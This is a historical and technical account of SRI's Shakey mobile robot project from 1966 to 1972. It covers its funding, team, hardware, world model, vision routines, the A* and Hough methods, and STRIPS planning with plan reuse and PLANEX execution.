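# The Shakey mobile robot project at SRI, 1966 to 1972

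## What the project set out to do, who did it and what they built

Shakey was a computer-controlled mobile robot that researchers at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI, now SRI International) in Menlo Park, California, built and experimented with from 1966 to 1972. When given a goal, such as pushing a certain box to a certain doorway, the robot's programs worked out a sequence of actions, drove the robot through real rooms and adjusted when something went wrong.

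The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) of the US Defense Department, which became DARPA in 1972, funded the project. SRI completed a first system in 1969 and a much more capable one in 1971. The two used nearly the same vehicle, but they ran from different computers, and the team rewrote most of the programs in between.

### From a memo to a contract

In November 1963 Charles Rosen, who led SRI's neural network research, wrote a memo proposing a mobile "automaton". His colleague Nils Nilsson (2010) recounts that Rosen wanted one machine to combine neural networks, which learn to recognise patterns from examples, with programs that reason with symbols. The two were then largely separate lines of work. Few mobile robots existed to learn from. One was the "Beast" at Johns Hopkins University. Controlled entirely by onboard electronics, it wandered white-walled corridors looking for dark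 power plugs and recharged itself when its batteries ran low.

A study group under Rosen turned the idea into a proposal, *Research in Intelligent Automata (Phase I)* (Nilsson, 1964), dated 29 April 1964 and addressed to the Defense Department's office for research and engineering. The programme would aim at tasks between those that machines could already do, such as flying drone aircraft on a fixed course, and those that looked out of reach, such as composing music. Examples included city-wide traffic control and unmanned vehicles. The proposed machine had two parts, a "cognitor" that would choose sub-goals and an "actor" that would choose the movements to reach them. Both depended on trainable pattern-recognition equipment like MINOS II, a learning machine SRI had already built. In one sample experiment, a small vehicle would learn to find a ball and kick it through a gap in a wall with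 a spring-loaded ram.

Getting the money took almost two more years. The group hired Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) as a consultant, and he spent two weeks at SRI in August 1964, some months after the first proposal. The group also made repeated trips to ARPA's office in the Pentagon and talked with Ruth Davis of the research and engineering office. Nilsson credits her with a prominent part in starting the project. In November 1964 Ivan Sutherland, then director of ARPA's Information Processing Techniques Office, issued a "work statement" describing the programme's goals. Sutherland left ARPA before a contract existed, which complicated matters, and SRI went through several more drafts. Work officially began on 17 March 1966. The Rome Air Development Center, an Air Force laboratory in New York State, administered the project for ARPA.

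Histories of Shakey date "the proposal" differently because there was more than one. The Computer History Museum's *Original Shakey proposal* is dated 1964, which fits the April document. Peter Hart, a member of the team, gives January 1965 in his part of *Shakey*, the retrospective by Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017). That date matches early drafts of a second proposal, "Application of Intelligent Automata to Reconnaissance". The entry *1967* on the robot-history website Cyberneticzoo reproduces the opening of the final version, dated 22 December 1965, which answers a request that the Rome centre had issued eight days earlier. The January drafts show that SRI had begun work before the request. SRI's *Publications* lists the reconnaissance title under contract AF 30(602)-4147, one of the two Rome contracts that paid for the first system, so the December 1965 proposal is the one that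 led directly to funded work.

### Reconnaissance or a test bed

The December 1965 proposal gave the project a military purpose. Its long-range goal was to have a machine, some time between 1970 and 1980, that could gather, process and transmit information in a hostile environment. Hart remembers a different motive, writing that Rosen wanted a test bed that would combine all the branches of artificial intelligence in one system for the first time: reasoning, planning, learning, vision, and the understanding of language and even speech.

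The two proposals support Hart's account. Their summaries match almost sentence for sentence, except that machines for "tasks" in 1964 became machines for "reconnaissance missions" in 1965. The research programme came first, and SRI fitted the application to it. Still, the application was not a pretence, because the 1964 proposal already listed tank-like patrol vehicles among its examples, and in its second sample experiment the vehicle left a home base to find an object and report on it. But the proposal also said that the form of the experiment mattered little as long as it exposed the basic problems.

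Rosen described the machine's uses differently to different audiences. In *Intelligent robots* (Maguire and Arnold, 1967), an article about the half-built vehicle in the trade magazine *Electronics*, he imagined it carrying a waste basket from one numbered room to another. "We could replace the mail boy, but it would be expensive," he said. Three years later, in *An Experimental Mobile Automaton* (Rosen, 1970), a paper for a conference on remotely operated equipment, he wrote of replacing people in places too hostile or too distant for direct control, and gave exploring the ground around a landed craft as an example. A scout out of radio contact would need most of the abilities that the test bed was meant to combine. However, the vehicle SRI built could not have explored such ground, because it could travel only on nearly flat floors.

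### Goals and ground rules

*Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984), a collection of excerpts from SRI's technical reports, includes parts of the project's first report, from 1966. The objective was to develop techniques that would let an automaton function independently in realistic environments. The two most important abilities were solving incompletely specified problems, for which the machine would have to devise its own intermediate goals, and improving with training.

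Four ground rules followed, and they explain much about what the team built.

- **A full-scale computer in control.** A powerful, programmable digital computer would direct the vehicle in real time. Earlier automata had run on a few simple circuits on board, and the team considered control by a large computer the essence of the project.
- **Simple hardware.** Jointed limbs and delicate grippers pose mechanical problems that have no bearing on how a program chooses actions, and even a very simple vehicle raises hard questions of that kind. The team also declined to design miniature computers. Small and powerful ones would arrive sooner or later, and until then a large one could control the vehicle through a cable or by radio.
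- **No extensive research on vision.** The report called visual perception probably one of the most important problems in the field. The authors nevertheless thought that existing methods would let the robot cope with surroundings rich enough to tax their control programs, while others carried on the research on perception. This rule did not last, because, as Hart recalls, the team found very little vision technology ready to use.
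- **A large environment.** The objects could be simple, but there had to be plenty of space for the machine to deal with. An extensive world would force the team to find efficient ways of representing it inside the computer.

Because of the second rule, SRI never gave Shakey arms, and the robot moved objects by pushing them. The 1966 report had still called for "at least rudimentary manipulative abilities", a drawing in the reconnaissance proposal showed retractable arms, and Maguire and Arnold reported in May 1967 that SRI would add them "eventually".

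### The people

Nilsson (1970) writes in *Research on Intelligent Automata*, a status report on the first system, that at least two dozen people at SRI made substantial contributions. Rosen was the principal investigator. Nilsson, who headed SRI's Learning Machine Group when he wrote the 1964 proposal, worked on route-finding, planning and the control of actions. Bertram Raphael had taught Rosen the programming language LISP at a summer course. He accepted SRI's offer in April 1965 because the group needed someone trained in artificial intelligence, and he later directed the work on Shakey for a time.

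Raphael, Nilsson and Hart devised A*, a method of finding the shortest route past obstacles. Hart and Richard Duda worked on finding straight lines in television pictures, while Claude Brice and Claude Fennema wrote routines that divided a picture into regions of even brightness. Duda and Nilsson designed the Markov table, the ordered list of conditions and actions in which the team wrote the robot's built-in skills.

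Cordell Green adapted automatic theorem proving to the robot's planning problems. Richard Fikes joined in about 1969, straight from his doctorate at Carnegie, and programmed STRIPS, the planner that replaced Green's method. John Munson, who had been in the 1964 study group with Alfred Brain, suggested the triangular table in which the second system stored its plans. Stephen Coles wrote the program that translated simple English commands into logic. Sven Wahlstrom photographed the vehicle while it was being built.

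For years the robot's official name was "the automaton". Hart suspects the team avoided "robot" because it sounded too much like science fiction, and Maguire and Arnold found that other pioneers in the field were also reluctant to use the word. The robot was nicknamed "Shakey" because an engineering flaw made it shake whenever it stopped abruptly, though one researcher thought the name disrespectful.

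### The vehicle

Shakey was a rack of electronics on wheels with a movable head on top. It had two battery-powered stepping motors, one driving the wheel on each side. A stepping motor turns through a small fixed angle for each electrical pulse, and on Shakey each step moved the vehicle 1/32 of an inch, so the computer could estimate distance by counting steps. The vehicle rolled straight ahead or back when both wheels turned together, and spun on the spot when they turned in opposite directions.

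The head carried a television camera and an optical range-finder, and its pivot was a little over four feet above the floor. It could pan 180 degrees to either side and tilt 60 degrees up or 45 degrees down, and other motors set the lens's focus and iris. The range-finder calculated distance by triangulation, using the angle at which reflected light came back. Rosen says it worked from 3 to 30 feet and was accurate to about 10 percent.

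The base had seven "cat-whisker" touch sensors around it and a push bar, which could tell light contact from hard contact. When a whisker touched something, circuits on the vehicle stopped the motors without waiting for the computer. The computer could override this reflex, and had to do so before the robot could push a box. The 1966 goals also included acoustic sensors, but none of the descriptions of the finished vehicle lists one.

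At first a cable connected the vehicle to the computer and limited its range. Two radio links then replaced the cable, one carrying television pictures to the computer and the other carrying commands and sensor readings in both directions. Each command began with the address of a module on the vehicle, such as a motor. The module stored the direction, speed and distance in its own register, carried out the movement and sent back a signal when the movement finished or was interrupted.

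### The rooms

Shakey's surroundings were, in the words of one SRI report, "real, but contrived". There were about half a dozen rooms, connected by doorways and separated by walls low enough for the researchers, but not Shakey, to see over. The objects inside were large rectangular blocks and wedges.

The team chose nearly every surface to suit the sensors. Evenly spaced fluorescent lights and pale walls and floors nearly eliminated shadows, and in the computer room the brightest spot was at most two and a half times as bright as the dimmest. The floor tiles had no markings that the camera could detect. A dark strip ran along the foot of the walls to show where the floor ended. The blocks were painted plain matt red, grey or white. The team first used black for contrast, but it reflected too little light for the range-finder. Red looked dark to the camera and still reflected enough.

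These arrangements fit poorly with the ground rule that existing vision methods should be good enough for a rich environment, since the team had to simplify the environment to suit the methods. The team did better on the rule about size. The second system's planner used a world model, a stored description of the rooms and their contents, which held close to two hundred statements. That is a tiny number, but most robots at MIT and Stanford University at the time were arms stacking blocks on a table.

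### Two computer systems

The first system ran on an SDS-940, a computer that several researchers used at the same time. It had 32K of core memory and stored programs on a magnetic drum until they were needed. Hart remarks that this main memory was smaller than one of the small caches in a modern laptop's processor. The programs kept two separate descriptions of the world, a map divided into grid squares and a set of logical statements, and the team had to maintain both. The first system could already collect several boxes in one place, and it could push a ramp up to a platform to reach a box on top. Analysing pictures took so much computation that the programs seldom checked whether a push had succeeded, and Rosen admits that the robot quite often failed at the ramp task.

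For the second system, SRI bought a Digital Equipment Corporation PDP-10 with 192K words of 36-bit memory, a little under 900,000 bytes. A smaller PDP-15 with 12K words passed commands and signals between the PDP-10 and the vehicle. The new machines were arriving in mid-1970, and the team completed the system in 1971. The system now kept a single world model, made up entirely of logical statements, and covered several rooms and the hallways between them instead of one laboratory room.

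Nilsson reprints the team's own division of the second system into five levels, from the bottom up:

1. The vehicle, its radio links, the PDP-15 and the connection to the PDP-10.
2. Low-level actions, which are basic commands such as roll, turn, tilt the head or take a picture.
3. Intermediate-level actions, which are prewritten skills such as going through a door or pushing a box. Each combines low-level actions with checks for error.
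4. STRIPS (the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver), which finds a sequence of intermediate-level actions that should reach the goal.
5. PLANEX, the executive program, which carries out the plan and watches its progress.

The upper levels depended on some techniques that were still new in the 1960s. The statements in the world model were in predicate calculus, a formal language for stating facts from which a program can draw conclusions. For example, INROOM(ROBOT,R1) means that the robot is in room R1. The language can also express that a box is in one of two rooms without specifying which, or that a rule holds for every object.

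In a search, a program works out what could follow from each action available in the present situation, then what could follow from each of those results, and so on until it reaches the goal. The number of possibilities soon becomes unmanageable, so a practical program needs a way to judge which ones to try first.

An automatic theorem prover is a program that shows that a statement follows logically from others. In Rosen's example, a computer that stores the facts that humans have hands and that Joe is human can deduce that Joe has hands, even though nobody entered that fact. Green used such a prover to plan a robot's actions. The program received statements about where the boxes were and what pushing does, and had to prove that a situation could exist in which all the boxes were in one place. The proof described that situation as the result of a particular series of pushes, which became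 the robot's plan.

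## How Shakey located itself, saw objects and moved

Green's prover could plan a series of pushes only because it already had statements about where the boxes were. In the second system, those statements came from the world model, and the programs that drove the robot and took its pictures had to keep the model accurate. Nilsson reprints the technical descriptions of these programs, mostly from two 1971 SRI reports.

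### The world model

The model described five classes of entity, and the team chose a set of basic predicates for each.

| Class | Sample statement | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms | ROOMSTATUS(RMYS,UNKNOWN) | The contents of room RMYS are unknown |
| Doors | JOINSROOMS(D1,R1,R2) | Door D1 joins rooms R1 and R2 |
| Wall faces | BOUNDSROOM(F1,R1,EAST) | Wall face F1 is the east side of room R1 |
| Objects | SHAPE(O1,WEDGE) | Object O1 is a wedge |
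| The robot | THETA(ROBOT,90) | The robot's heading is 90 degrees to the left of the y-axis |

Distances were measured in feet along axes parallel to the walls. Any rectangular area, including a hallway, counted as a room, and any opening between two rooms counted as a door, even if it could not be closed. Each object's radius was that of a circle drawn around it, so the route-planning programs could treat both boxes and wedges as discs.

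In *Robot Research at Stanford Research Institute*, a lecture for a symposium in Tokyo, Raphael (1972) explains why the team gave up the first system's separate grid map. The grid suited geometric calculations but could not hold descriptions, while the planner needed logical statements. The SDS-940 had too little memory for the programs to change the grid and the statements at once, and keeping track of when they no longer matched soon became unmanageable.

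The single model that replaced the earlier two still used grids. According to the technical description, each room and wall face had a small grid marking the parts that the robot had not yet explored, and a statement in the model pointed to that grid. This largely reconciles the account of one model replacing two with Hart's description, in Kuipers and colleagues, of the logical statements as "augmenting" a form of the old grid model.

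Shakey's model had to be updated when the robot moved, because its coordinates changed and a statement that it was next to a box could become false. In the April 1971 design, action routines had to correct only the basic statements. Every other statement carried a record of the basic statements it depended on. When a program fetched one of these dependent statements, the system deleted it if the basic statements it depended on were no longer all in the model. The team could therefore add new predicates without rewriting the action routines, although the finished routines also changed some "next to" statements directly.

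### Keeping track of position

Shakey had ten low-level actions. Programs could pan or tilt the head, adjust the focus or iris, set the picture format, take a picture, read the range-finder, roll, turn, and override the touch reflexes. Because the robot moved slowly, a program that ordered a roll could continue with other work until it needed information from the model that the roll would change, such as the robot's position. A roll could also fail. Contact with a whisker or a box slipping off the push bar could stop it early, and if the bar met something immovable, the robot backed away 6 inches.

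Shakey moved 1/32 of an inch per motor step, so a 10-foot roll took 3,840 steps. The step count was dependable because photocells watched a perforated disc on each motor's shaft, and the electronics held back each new step until the motor had finished the last one. But the count measured only how far the wheels had turned, so the position calculated from it could still be wrong if a wheel slipped or a turn ended slightly off. A heading error of 5 degrees at the start would put the robot more than 10 inches to one side after 10 feet.

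Shakey's model stored an estimated error with each estimate of the robot's position and heading. According to Raphael, every move increased the estimated error. Before relying on the position, routines compared the error with a tolerance. If the error was too large, they called a program that corrected the position using a room corner or doorway edge as a landmark.

The landmark program used the model to choose a landmark that should be visible, giving priority to those that were near and needed little panning. It pointed the camera at the landmark, took a picture, traced the dark strip at the foot of the wall and fitted long straight lines to it. It located a corner by finding where two lines met, and a doorway by finding the end of a line and checking that the gap beyond was wide enough to pass through.

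A point in a picture shows only a direction from the camera, but if the point is known to lie on the floor, its distance can be calculated from the camera's height. Shakey's camera pivoted 4 feet 1½ inches above the floor, so a line of sight 30 degrees below the horizontal reached the floor about 7.1 feet away. Shakey determined its heading from the foot of the wall, whose direction was in the model.

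Duda, in a 1970 note that Nilsson reprints, gives the accuracy as 5 to 10 percent of the range, with the heading correct to within 5 degrees. In his test the wall was 7.5 feet away, so the error would be 4.5 to 9 inches. He attributed the limit to the pan and tilt mechanism. The geometry supports this, because at 29 degrees instead of 30, the line of sight reaches the floor 4 percent farther away. The errors were random, so sighting a second landmark would reduce them. Pointing the camera and switching it on took most of the time. The television equipment was normally off because it drained the batteries, and once on, it needed about ten seconds before it could take a picture.

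### Finding objects in a picture

The computer received pictures of 120 by 120 or 240 by 240 elements, each with one of 32 levels of grey. The second system used a few special routines, each to answer one question, and never interpreted a whole scene. Several of these routines relied on LOBLOC, which located an object precisely when its rough position was already known.

LOBLOC needed at least two of the object's lower corners in view, and preferably three. The robot had to be in the same room and to have its own position relative to the walls correct to about a foot. The routine then worked as follows:

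1. It aimed the camera at the spot on the floor where the object should be, and took a picture at only 60-line resolution to save computing time.
2. It calculated from the model where the bottom of the wall should appear and erased everything above that line. This removed the dark strips, door frames and other likely sources of confusion.
3. It divided the rest into small regions of constant brightness and merged neighbouring regions, using two rules based on the difference in brightness along their shared boundary. It discarded any region smaller than four picture elements.
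4. It picked out the floor by scoring each region on its area, brightness, height in the picture and ratio of squared perimeter to area. The floor should be large, bright and low, with a long outline for its area.
5. Among the regions touching the floor, it looked for a large one near the middle of the picture and took that as one face of the object. It chose the second face in the same way from regions that touched both the floor and the first face.
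6. It followed the boundary between these faces and the floor. The lowest point was the middle corner, and the routine found the corners on either side by fitting straight lines to the boundary.
7. It assumed that the object was resting on the floor, converted the corners to floor coordinates by the same geometry as for landmarks, and entered the result in the model.

The reports give no measured accuracy for LOBLOC. It calculated an object's location from the robot's estimated position, so any error in that estimate carried over to the object's location.

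Another routine, CLEARPATH, checked whether the path ahead was clear. It searched the trapezoid that the robot's path formed in the camera picture for sudden changes in brightness, and used the range-finder to detect large objects close by. When the camera pointed steeply downwards, the program picked up the texture of the supposedly unmarked floor tiles and reported obstacles that were not there. Ignoring very short edges would fix this. Shadows and reflections could still cause false alarms, and the team saw no remedy for some of these except a more thorough analysis of the scene.

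Duda was working on such an analysis. His method scored every region for each of fourteen labels, including floor, door, clock and doorknob, then searched for the highest-scoring set of labels that obeyed the rules about which things can be neighbours. In an invented scene of ten regions, choosing the highest-scoring label for each region separately would have mislabelled half. But in October 1970 the team had not begun writing the programs to measure the scores from real pictures.

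In its December 1968 report, written while the first system was under development, the team called the first step towards a general ability to see "very small indeed". That judgement still held for the second system, whose vision routines worked because the programs already had a good idea of what the camera would show. Duda counted vision in a partly known world among the field's major unsolved problems.

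### A better way to find straight lines

This work also produced a method for finding straight lines in pictures, which became far more widely used than the routines themselves. Once a program has marked the points where brightness changes sharply, it must find which of them lie on straight lines. Testing the line through every pair of 1,000 points means testing 499,500 lines.

Paul Hough had patented a quicker approach in 1962. Duda and Hart (1972), in *Use of the Hough Transformation To Detect Lines and Curves in Pictures*, gave it the form now in general use, which describes a line by the equation

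ρ = x cos θ + y sin θ

Here ρ is the line's distance from the origin, with a plus or minus sign, and θ is the angle of the perpendicular from the origin to the line. Many lines pass through a point (x, y), and the equation gives ρ for each θ. On a graph of ρ against θ, each picture point becomes a curve, and the curves for points on the same line cross at one place. For example, the points (0,2), (1,1) and (2,0) all give ρ = 1.41 when θ is 45 degrees.

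The program divides the graph into cells and adds one to the count of every cell that a curve passes through. A cell with a high count corresponds to a line through many points. With nine values of θ, 1,000 points take 9,000 calculations.

Hough's version described lines by slope and intercept. Both can grow without limit as a line approaches the vertical, so no finite table can cover every line. Hough therefore proposed scanning each picture twice, at right angles. With the new formula, θ stays between 0 and 180 degrees and ρ cannot exceed the size of the picture. Hart (2009), in *How the Hough Transform Was Invented*, credits Azriel Rosenfeld with first writing Hough's idea as algebra and suggesting the array of counters. Hart took the angle-and-distance description from integral geometry, a branch of mathematics that studies random lines and shapes.

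Duda and Hart tried the method on a 120 by 120 television picture of a box. It found nine groups of points, all on real edges, and missed two edges on top of the box. One had too few points to meet the threshold, and the other fell between two of the angles tested, which were 20 degrees apart. Lowering the threshold far enough to find one of the missing edges would also have produced a false line, because the method does not check whether the points on a line are adjacent.

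The transform came out of the Shakey project, but there is no good evidence that Shakey used it. Hart says that he devised it while developing Shakey's vision system, but not that the robot ran it. Nilsson's descriptions of the routines do not mention it. LOBLOC merged regions and fitted lines to their boundaries. The landmark program fitted long lines to the foot of the wall, a task that would have suited the transform, but its description does not give the method.

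### Markov tables

STRIPS built its plans from intermediate-level actions, which the team wrote as Markov tables, named after the mathematician Markov's ordered lists of rules. In the simplest form, the program reads down the conditions in a table until it finds one that is true, carries out the action beside it, and starts again from the top.

For example, the routine for entering an adjoining room first checks that the robot is in the right starting room and looks up in the model whether the door's status is open, closed or unknown. The main part of the table follows.

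| Condition | Action |
|---|---|
| The robot is in front of the door, and the door is open | Go through |
| The robot is near the door, and the door is open | Line up with the door |
| The robot is near the door, and its status is unknown | Photograph the door |
| The door is closed | Return to the calling program |
| Always true | Drive to a point near the door |

If the robot starts across the room from an open door, only the last condition holds, so it drives towards the door. If it arrives directly in front, the next pass through the table sends it through. If it ends up near the door but off to one side, it lines up first. If something stops it on the way, the last condition is again the only true one, so it drives towards the door again. The table needs no separate instructions for each mishap because the action depends on where the robot is now rather than where it should have been.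 This is the April 1971 design, which the team had not yet coded. The finished routine, GOTHRUDR, drove to the door and then called another routine that used the whiskers, if necessary, to feel a way through.

A table like this could repeat a useless action forever, so the finished system counted how often it found each line's condition true. By default, it carried out the line's action the first three times and left the table on the fourth. The designers admitted that counting repeats was an indirect and possibly very poor measure of progress.

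Each routine updated the model, and its caller checked the model to find out whether the routine had succeeded, instead of receiving a success or failure message. The team chose this design because mistakes usually happened in low-level routines that could not correct them, and passing error messages upwards would have left the top level with a bewildering variety to interpret. The drawback was some duplicated work, because a caller might repeat a test that the routine below had just made.

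Pushing a box used most of these parts. The robot drove to a spot behind the box, rolled forward until a whisker touched it, switched off the touch reflexes and pushed. It stopped when the box was close enough to its target or had passed it, when the push bar met hard resistance, or when the whisker lost contact. If the robot could not get behind the box, the routine failed.

### Choosing a route

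To drive across a room the robot needed a route around the objects in it. The project's best-known answer, A*, appeared in print in 1968. It gives each point it might visit a score

f = g + h

where g is the length of the best route found so far from the start to that point, and h is an estimate of the distance still to go. It always continues from the point with the lowest f, and stops when that point is the goal.

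Suppose a robot at (0,0) has to reach (8,0), and an obstacle forces it to go around by either corner A at (4,3) or corner B at (4,−4). Let h be the straight-line distance to the goal. A is 5 units from both the start and the goal, so f(A) = 10. B is about 5.66 units from each, so f(B) is about 11.3. The search continues from A and reaches the goal with a total of 10. That is lower than 11.3, so the search stops without continuing from B.

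Stopping is safe because h never exceeds the true remaining distance, so no route through B can be shorter than 11.3. If the estimate at A had been 7 instead of 5, f(A) would have been 12, and the search would have gone through B, reached the goal at 11.3 and stopped with the longer route. A* always finds a shortest route, if one exists, as long as h never overestimates.

In Kuipers and colleagues, Hart adds a second guarantee, that A* considers the smallest possible number of alternatives. This holds only compared with methods that also always find the shortest route and have no better information about the distance remaining. The estimates must also be consistent, meaning that h never falls by more than the length of a step between two points. Straight-line distance meets this condition. Several leading journals rejected the A* paper. Hart suspects they sent it to mathematicians, who were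 unimpressed by proofs limited to finite networks of points.

The second system planned routes within a room differently, using a routine called FINDPATH that worked backwards from the goal. If a straight line from the robot to the goal was clear, the robot took it. Otherwise FINDPATH treated the first object in the way as a circle and drew tangents to it from both the robot and the goal. The tangents met at one point on each side of the object, giving two possible turning points. FINDPATH then tested whether the robot could reach either point directly, and if not, repeated the process from there. When the robot had to push a box, FINDPATH also allowed for the box's width and the space the robot needed to get behind it.

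This was a breadth-first search, which examined all routes with one turning point before any with two, so the first route it found had the fewest straight legs but was not always the shortest. In the example above both routes have two legs, so a search of this kind would not favor the one through A. Raphael told his Tokyo audience that the robot computed the shortest path, but according to the technical description, the team chose fewest legs over minimum distance to reduce the robot's later "thinking and execution time". Every extra leg could require another turn, another check of the error estimate and perhaps another wait for the camera, while a slightly longer route only required the robot to roll a few more feet.

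If the robot bumped into an object that was not in the model, the driving routine backed the robot away, added the object to the model and planned a new route around it.

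## How Shakey planned, recovered from failure and reused plans

Shakey could drive around an unexpected box using one built-in skill, but fetching a box from another room required several skills in the right order. A planning program had to find that order.

### Planning by proof

The first system planned with Green's theorem prover. An axiom in ordinary logic is always true, but a robot's position changes, so Green added the state of the world to every statement that could change. For example, At(A,S0) means that the robot is at A in the starting state S0, which remains true after the robot leaves.

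In an example from Raphael, the robot is at A and an open window, W, is at B. The expression go(A,B,S0) stands for the state that results if the robot goes from A to B, starting in S0. The program has to prove that there is a state in which W is closed, and the proof produces this one:

shut(W, go(A,B,S0))

Read from the inside out, this is a plan: go from A to B, then shut the window.

The plan works only if the window is still open when the robot arrives. It was open in S0, but the move produces a new state, and the prover cannot infer that facts true in S0 are still true. It needs an axiom that an open window stays open when the robot moves, and similar axioms for the other facts that each action does not change. This is known as the frame problem.

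Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, saw two drawbacks in planning by theorem proving. The more serious, in their view, was that after every move in a trial plan, the prover might have to prove again that a box was still in the same place. The other was that one search for a proof had to settle both which actions to try and what followed from the facts in each state. They called the result "gross inefficiency".

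The first system also had trouble carrying out its plans. A simple program translated each plan directly into calls to the movement routines, with no step for checking progress. Raphael writes that a long plan had virtually no chance of success, even if it was essentially correct.

Photographs in *1967* of the ramp task, in which Shakey had to push a box off a platform, date from 7 October 1969. Nilsson and Fikes still described STRIPS as unfinished a year later, so the photographs show the first system. How much the robot demonstrated is less certain, because the photographs show stages of the task that could come from one run or several, and Raphael's examples of typical problems for this system, going to a given position and pushing three objects together, are simpler. Since Rosen admitted frequent failures, the first system could probably do the ramp task, but not dependably.

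### How STRIPS found a plan

In STRIPS, Fikes and Nilsson kept the theorem prover but used it only to check what was true in one state of the world at a time, such as whether the robot was in a certain room. A separate search chose the actions. It used the method of the General Problem Solver, an earlier program by Allen Newell and his colleagues, which looked for differences between the present situation and the goal and then for actions that would reduce them.

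STRIPS avoided most of the frame problem by assuming that anything an action's description did not mention stayed the same. Each description, called an operator, had three parts.

- **Precondition:** what must be true before the robot can perform the action.
- **Delete list:** statements to remove from the model because the action may make them false.
- **Add list:** statements to put into the model because the action makes them true.

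*Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) illustrates the method with two operators. The lowercase letters are variables that can stand for any box, door or room.

| Operator | Precondition | Delete | Add |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOTHRU(d,x,y): go through door d from room x to room y | The robot is in x, and d connects x to y | The robot's old room | The robot is in y |
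| PUSHTHRU(b,d,x,y): push box b through door d from x to y | The robot and b are in x, and d connects x to y | The old rooms of the robot and b | The robot and b are in y |

STRIPS then repeated four steps:

1. Take a goal or subgoal and try to prove that it is true in the current model. If the proof succeeds, go to step 4.
2. If the proof fails, find an operator whose add list would allow it to continue.
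3. Make that operator's precondition the new subgoal, and return to step 1.
4. If the main goal is true, stop. Otherwise apply the operator whose precondition is now true, which produces a new model, and return to step 1.

In the 1972 example, the robot is in room R1 and BOX1 is in room R2. Door D1 connects R1 and R2, door D2 connects R2 and R3, and by a general rule, doors work in both directions. The goal is to have a box in R1.

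STRIPS first tries to prove that a box is already in R1. The proof fails, but it could continue if the model contained INROOM(BOX1,R1). PUSHTHRU can add that statement, so STRIPS selects PUSHTHRU(BOX1,d,x,R1), but has not yet chosen the door d or the starting room x.

The precondition of this push is that BOX1 and the robot are both in room x and that door d connects x to R1. If x is R2 and d is D1, the only unmet condition is that the robot must be in R2. STRIPS therefore looks for an operator that can add INROOM(ROBOT,R2), and finds GOTHRU. The robot is in R1 and D1 connects R1 to R2, so the precondition of GOTHRU(D1,R1,R2) is already true.

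STRIPS can now apply GOTHRU, which deletes INROOM(ROBOT,R1) and adds INROOM(ROBOT,R2). That makes the precondition of the push true, so STRIPS applies PUSHTHRU(BOX1,D1,R2,R1), which deletes the statements placing the robot and the box in R2 and adds statements placing both in R1.

| Model | Robot's room | BOX1's room |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | R1 | R2 |
| After GOTHRU(D1,R1,R2) | R2 | R2 |
| After PUSHTHRU(BOX1,D1,R2,R1) | R1 | R1 |

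The original proof now succeeds, and the two operators, in this order, form the plan. STRIPS found the push first, even though it comes last in the plan. The robot has not moved yet, because STRIPS made all these changes in hypothetical copies of the model.

Most problems were harder than this because several operators might help with the same subgoal. STRIPS then had to search a tree of possibilities, and even short plans took minutes to find.

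### Saving plans

The plan above is of little use later unless BOX1 is in R2 again. The team therefore extended STRIPS to turn each finished plan into a macro operator, a general version of the plan with variables in place of particular rooms, doors and boxes.

Replacing every name with a variable could have made a plan too general, because some names may be essential. If the only available push worked from R2 to R1, for instance, the first action would have to end in R2. Simple replacement could also make a plan less general than necessary. In the example, the box ends up in the room where the robot started, but the two actions don't require this.

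STRIPS began by giving each occurrence of a name in the plan's starting conditions its own variable, even when the same name occurred twice. It then repeated its original proofs with the variables in place, and made two variables equal, or restored a particular name, where a proof depended on it. The box-fetching plan became:

GOTHRU(d,x,y), PUSHTHRU(b,e,y,z)

The robot goes from any room x into a neighbouring room y and pushes a box from there into a room z, which may be x.

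STRIPS stored the macro operator in a triangle table, which recorded why each step was in the plan. In plain words, the table for this plan looks like this:

| | True at the start | Added by GOTHRU | Added by PUSHTHRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for GOTHRU | The robot is in x; door d connects x to y | | |
| Needed for PUSHTHRU | Box b is in y; door e connects y to z | The robot is in y | |
| True at the end | | | The robot and b are in z |

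The entries for the actions form a triangle because no action can supply a condition for an earlier one. STRIPS could also use the table to extract part of a plan. Suppose a saved plan closes a door and turns off a light, but the new task is only to turn off the light. STRIPS could work backwards from that result, keeping only the steps that produced it or supplied a condition for another step it kept. In one example from Fikes and colleagues, this reduces a plan from seven steps to three.

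Generalising plans introduced an error that the team had to correct. For example, a plan might push BOX1 to one place and then BOX2 to another, and its triangle table would list both final positions as results. In the general version, the boxes become variables a and b. If STRIPS later used the same box for both variables but kept two different destinations, the plan would put one box in two places at once.

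The second push should have deleted the box's first position, but the general table kept the deletions from the original problem, in which the boxes were different. To fix this, STRIPS attached a condition to the first result, so that "a is at the first place" became "if a and b are different, a is at the first place". If a later step depended on that result, STRIPS also made it a precondition of the plan that a and b differ.

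To measure the benefit of saved plans, Fikes and colleagues ran STRIPS on a series of problems with and without them.

| Task | Time without saved plans | Time with saved plans |
|---|---|---|
| Push two boxes together, then enter the next room | 3 min 5 s | 3 min 5 s |
| Do the same with other boxes, starting one room away | 9 min 42 s | 3 min 54 s |
| Go through two doors, the second of them closed | 7 min 3 s | 6 min 34 s |
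| Enter a room and push three boxes together | 14 min 9 s | 4 min 37 s |
| Cross to a fourth room, opening a door on the way, and push together two pairs of boxes | No solution | 9 min 13 s |

The last plan had 11 steps. Another series of eight problems led to a 19-step plan for fetching three boxes from three rooms and pushing them together. The problems were suited to reuse, since the team designed the first series to illustrate it and each later problem resembled an earlier one. Even so, the third problem took only 29 seconds less with saved plans. The trials also tested planning rather than the robot, and included operators for opening and closing doors, which Shakey could not do.

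### Carrying out a plan

PLANEX ran the latest step in the plan that would now lead to the goal. It first checked whether the goal was already true. If not, it checked whether the last step alone would be enough, then the last two steps, and so on back to the beginning. When it found a part of the plan whose requirements were all true in the model, it ran the first action in that part and then repeated the checks, starting with the goal.

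In the box-fetching example, if the robot failed to get through the door and was still in R1, PLANEX would run GOTHRU again. If the robot was already in R2, PLANEX would skip GOTHRU and start with the push. If someone had moved BOX1 to R3 and the model recorded the change, no part of the plan would work, because no door connects R3 and R1. PLANEX would then call STRIPS for a new plan.

PLANEX used the triangle table to determine which facts the remaining steps depended on. If an action left the robot facing the wrong way, for example, PLANEX ignored the error unless a later step depended on the robot's heading. It could also correct some of STRIPS's mistakes. Occasionally a plan contained an action followed by another that undid it, and PLANEX would skip both because the robot could already carry out the later part of the plan.

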